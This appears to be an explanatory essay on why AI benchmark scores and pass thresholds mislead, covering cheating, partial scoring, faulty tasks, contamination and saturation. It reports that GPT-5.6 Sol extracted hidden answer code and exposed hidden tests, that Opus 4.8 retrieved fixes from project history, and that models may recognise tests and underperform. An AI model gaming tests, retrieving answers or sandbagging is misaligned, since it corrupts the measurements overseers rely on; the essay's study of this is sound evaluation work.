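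METR had this problem on a much larger scale. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

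| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

With a threshold of one 40-hour working week, Sol's estimate would fail under the first treatment and pass under the other two. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

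METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a prize, because nobody should win one by stealing the answers. It is riskier when the aim is to rule out a danger, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Evaluators could instead close the loophole and run the task again, though a capable model may find another. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions affect how often models cheat, so a complete threshold would specify those too.

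METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it came from METR's judgement, not the measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

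### Partial credit

Evaluators also have to decide how to score work that is nearly right. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim when the evidence is spread across emails, a bank account and an old report. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The benchmark's binary score is the share of tasks on which a model gets full marks, while its partial score is the model's average mark. If a model gets full marks on one task and 60% on each of four others, its binary score is 20% and its partial score is 68%.

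| Model, when it can combine several actions in one step | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.8 would pass a 50% threshold on the partial score but fall far below it on the binary score. The choice of score also affects the ranking, since Opus 4.7 is five points ahead of GPT-5.5 on one score and slightly behind on the other.

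On long tasks, a model's average partial score is normally much higher than the share of tasks it fully completes. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score will average 95%, but it will complete only about 25% of tasks. At 99% per checkpoint, it will complete about 76%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore raise a model above a threshold for full completion while its partial score rises only slightly.

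OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, whereas the benchmark's creators treat the binary score as primary. It also comes from a later release and covers only the tasks that work without internet access, which are 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent* (2026). Anyone who compared it with Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6% would think performance had more than tripled in a few months. Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a better comparison, but it comes from a different set of tasks. OpenAI adds in a footnote that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1.

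"Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 could mean a score of 48% or 100%, because the score depends on efficiency as well as on finishing the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squaring the result. A model that finished every level but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of the games.

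The right score depends on whether a person will be there to fix the model's mistakes, as in the earlier example of a five-step attack.

### Faulty tasks

So far we have assumed that the tasks are sound. If correct answers are marked wrong on a share *b* of them, the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly is 1 − *b*. The table shows how this affects a cut score of 80%.

| Share of tasks that reject correct answers | Highest honest score | Share of sound tasks a model must solve to reach 80% |
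|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 16% | 84% | 95% |
| 30% | 70% | Out of reach |

The person who set the cut score may never know that it has become stricter, and a model with a dangerous capability could score below it.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is close to the third row. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model reads a description and changes the code, and it passes if the changed code satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems, and three experts independently reviewed every candidate.

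SWE-bench Verified still contains many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In one case the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description, so a programmer who fixes the problem and picks another name fails.

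OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a harder and more "contamination-resistant" successor. OpenAI withdrew its advice less than five months after giving it, following an audit of the 731 public tasks. A review using an automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a review by human engineers found 34.1%.

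Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because the tests check too little and an incomplete fix can pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks by the pipeline's count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Without those tasks, the highest honest score would be about 77% and 75%, respectively. These ceilings are rough, because a broken task is not always impossible, but the best models had already reached 80.3%.

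Mathematics benchmarks have the same trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If a correct answer to any of those 19 would have been marked wrong, the highest score a model could have earned with correct answers on the old Tier 4 was 62%. On the new version, Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

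Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, but the rankings stayed much the same. A threshold that required a model to beat some earlier model would still have been usable, but a threshold of 70% on Tier 4 would have gone from probably impossible to easy for the best models.

Computer-use benchmarks have similar faults. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs from five benchmarks that automated checkers had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval from 10% to 22%. In 10.7% of the runs, the model had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. If a model scored 48% and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, its corrected score would be about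 54%, which would change a fail to a pass at a pass threshold of 50%.

An auditor who checks only failures can only raise scores. Dong and colleagues point out that their audit could not find false successes, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on problems a model had struggled with. Someone should also check a random sample of passes before anyone relies on a corrected score.

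Careful checking before a benchmark is launched helps, though SWE-bench Verified shows that having three experts review each problem may not be enough. OpenAI notes that newer models make faults much easier to find. Evaluators should expect more corrections to the benchmark after they set a threshold, and decide beforehand how to handle them.

### Contamination

If OpenAI's audit is right, 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, or 485 problems, which would mean it solved at least 67 of the faulty ones. A lucky guess may have been enough for some of these, but a model could also pass by remembering the original fix.

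Contamination means that a model has had access to a benchmark's tasks or answers. OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew of this setting from a later version of the software.

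OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

If a model has memorised 20% of the answers and can solve half of the remaining tasks, it scores 60% instead of 50%. Such contamination can therefore produce a false pass, while faulty tasks tend to produce false fails. The two errors may partly cancel out, but the score doesn't show whether they have.

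A model may also look up the answer during the test. Many coding tasks include the project's history, which can contain the human-written fix. Hyrax (2026) reports that the software company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix from the history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This is a smaller fall than if the model had failed every task where it had retrieved the fix, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking. When a model retrieves an answer, the test hasn't measured its ability, but the model may still have it.

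Evaluators can prevent this kind of cheating fairly easily. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running tests without network access and deleting all project history after the date of the original problem. Contamination is harder to prevent because evaluators seldom know everything a model was trained on. They can keep tasks private, as ARC Prize does. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions. But a developer may still have access to private tasks, as with OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

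Another approach is to write new tasks after the model's training has ended. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have read about the older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
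| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Both models would pass a 50% threshold on the original test and fail it on the new one. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. An evaluator could check whether they are harder by giving both sets to human experts.

Epoch AI goes further by testing models on unsolved problems from a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. This guards against memorised answers because, according to Epoch AI, the training data of every model it has tested ends before anyone had published a solution. But nobody knows how many of the problems can be solved, so nobody can say what score a perfect mathematician would get.

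### Saturation and the ARC tests

When the best systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them. Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified for this reason. The second and third models on its list solved three and four fewer problems than Opus 5, differences that could easily be due to chance. A threshold on such a benchmark is also useless as a warning, since every new model will exceed it. The zone of ambiguity that Anthropic described for its biology tests arose in much the same way.

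The ARC tests have saturated repeatedly. The first, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019 and consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The ARC Prize had a threshold of 85%, close to what people generally achieve, according to DigitPatrox. ARC Prize also kept a public leaderboard, which limited computing costs to $10,000 per entry.

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). Only the second score passed the 85% threshold, and that run exceeded the cost limit. OpenAI did not disclose its price. Willison (2024) reports in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the smaller configuration cost $6,677 on the 400 public puzzles. If price rose in proportion to computing, the larger configuration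 would have cost about $1.1 million on the same puzzles.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested. A customer who read "o3 passed 85%" could not buy the system that had done so. A threshold should therefore specify the exact version of the model, and an evaluator who uses it to decide on a release should test the version that will be released.

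François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought ARC-AGI-1 was already close to saturation. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports that he expected o3 to score under 30% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. By September 2026, Astra had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with games. For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid each of them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4%. But about six months after the benchmark's release, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits that it had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people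 from machines.

### A moved goalpost or a better test

ARC Prize has a good defence if a sceptic says that it produces a harder test whenever a machine passes one. Chollet was already describing ARC-AGI-2 when o3 got its result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes six months of work on ARC-AGI-3 and names abilities the older puzzles left out, including exploration, memory and working out one's own goal. ARC Prize keeps the old results on its leaderboard and has shown that ordinary people can do the new tasks. It also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it did not contradict itself when it declined to call Astra AGI.

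The weakness is that the designers choose tasks meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so current models start with low scores however capable they are in other ways. GPT-5.5's 0.4% was therefore poor evidence of how far models were from human intelligence in general. The rapid rise that followed shows that it was also poor evidence of how long they would need to catch up.

ARC Prize accepts part of this. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. On this view, AGI arrives when nobody can devise another test that people pass and machines fail. This is a sensible research programme, but it is not a pass threshold, because nobody could write down a score now and use it to settle the question later.

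A new benchmark can be worse than the one it replaces, even when there was a good reason to replace it. SWE-bench Pro was meant to be more realistic and less prone to contamination than SWE-bench Verified, but it has nearly twice the share of known broken tasks. An evaluator who changes tests should run both on the same models for a while. If the old threshold was 80% and models that scored 80% on the old test score about 45% on the new one, 45% is a reasonable starting point for the new threshold. Otherwise the evaluator has to guess, probably after seeing the latest model's result.

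### When the score stops tracking the ability

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its harness is fixed, its tasks are checked and its answers are kept secret. A company could have set 80% on a checked version of the original OSWorld benchmark as its threshold for deciding that a model can do office work on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 would have passed with 83.5%. But the median task in that benchmark took a person about two minutes, and the same model completed only 20.6% of the longer workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. In a comparison that included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, no model completed any of the longest tasks, which take people more than 163 minutes.

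A test made of two-minute tasks was a fair way to follow progress when no model could do them. It became a poor one when models mastered short tasks without learning to keep track of long ones. Developers may make this happen sooner by training models on tasks similar to those in the test, because that raises the score more than it raises the wider ability.

A low score can mislead too. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics when it was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI knew the model was capable, so it looked for a fault in the test. An outside evaluator with less information might have accepted the score. This is also an example of poor elicitation, which earlier caused trouble with persona prompts in the imitation game.

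The earlier warning about models that recognise a test and underperform applies to benchmarks too. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

The best protection is a second, more direct test that evaluators choose in advance and run when the benchmark gives a worrying result. OpenAI had something like this for Astra. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could have come from memory, and its 39% on newer flaws is hard to interpret. But experts found that Astra, without its safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers. That finding is much closer to what the company's Critical threshold describes than either score.

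### What can be fixed beforehand

Evaluators can settle most of the test conditions and scoring rules before they see a result. Some of the benchmarks above already do part of this.

| What to fix | Example of a precise rule |
|---|---|
| Harness | ARC Prize's Standard harness, with the model at its highest reasoning setting |
| Budget | $300 and 72 hours for each problem, as in Epoch AI's test on unsolved problems |
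| Attempts | One for each problem, as in the same test |
| Scoring | Full marks only; cheating counts as failure |
| Version of the tasks | FrontierMath v2, released on 12 June 2026 |
| Revision | If auditors find a faulty task, remove it and rescore every model |

The plan should also cover small scoring conventions, such as how to count a task that has no valid score. When the setup failed for one of the 82 OSWorld tasks, *RSIAgent* counted that task as zero. This can lower a total by up to 1.2 points, which is more than the gap between some leading models.

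The rule for adjusting a threshold when its benchmark is revised needs more care than it usually gets. Suppose a threshold required a model to solve half of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath, which is 25. Only 43 problems remain after the correction. If the threshold stays at 25 problems, a model must now solve 58% of them, and if it stays at half, a model needs only 22. Whoever wrote the threshold could settle this in one sentence in advance. If an evaluator has to choose after a model has solved 23 problems, that choice determines whether the model passes.

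Other things cannot be settled in advance. Evaluators can't list faulty tasks that no one has found yet, and outsiders can't know everything that will be in a future model's training data. Nobody can guarantee that the score will keep tracking the ability or harm it stands for, or that the model will perform as well as it can. Evaluators can still plan their checks in advance by setting a date for auditing the tasks, committing to write new ones after each model's training ends, and naming the people who will decide whether the benchmark is still fit for use. Those people should not work for the company whose model is about to take the test.
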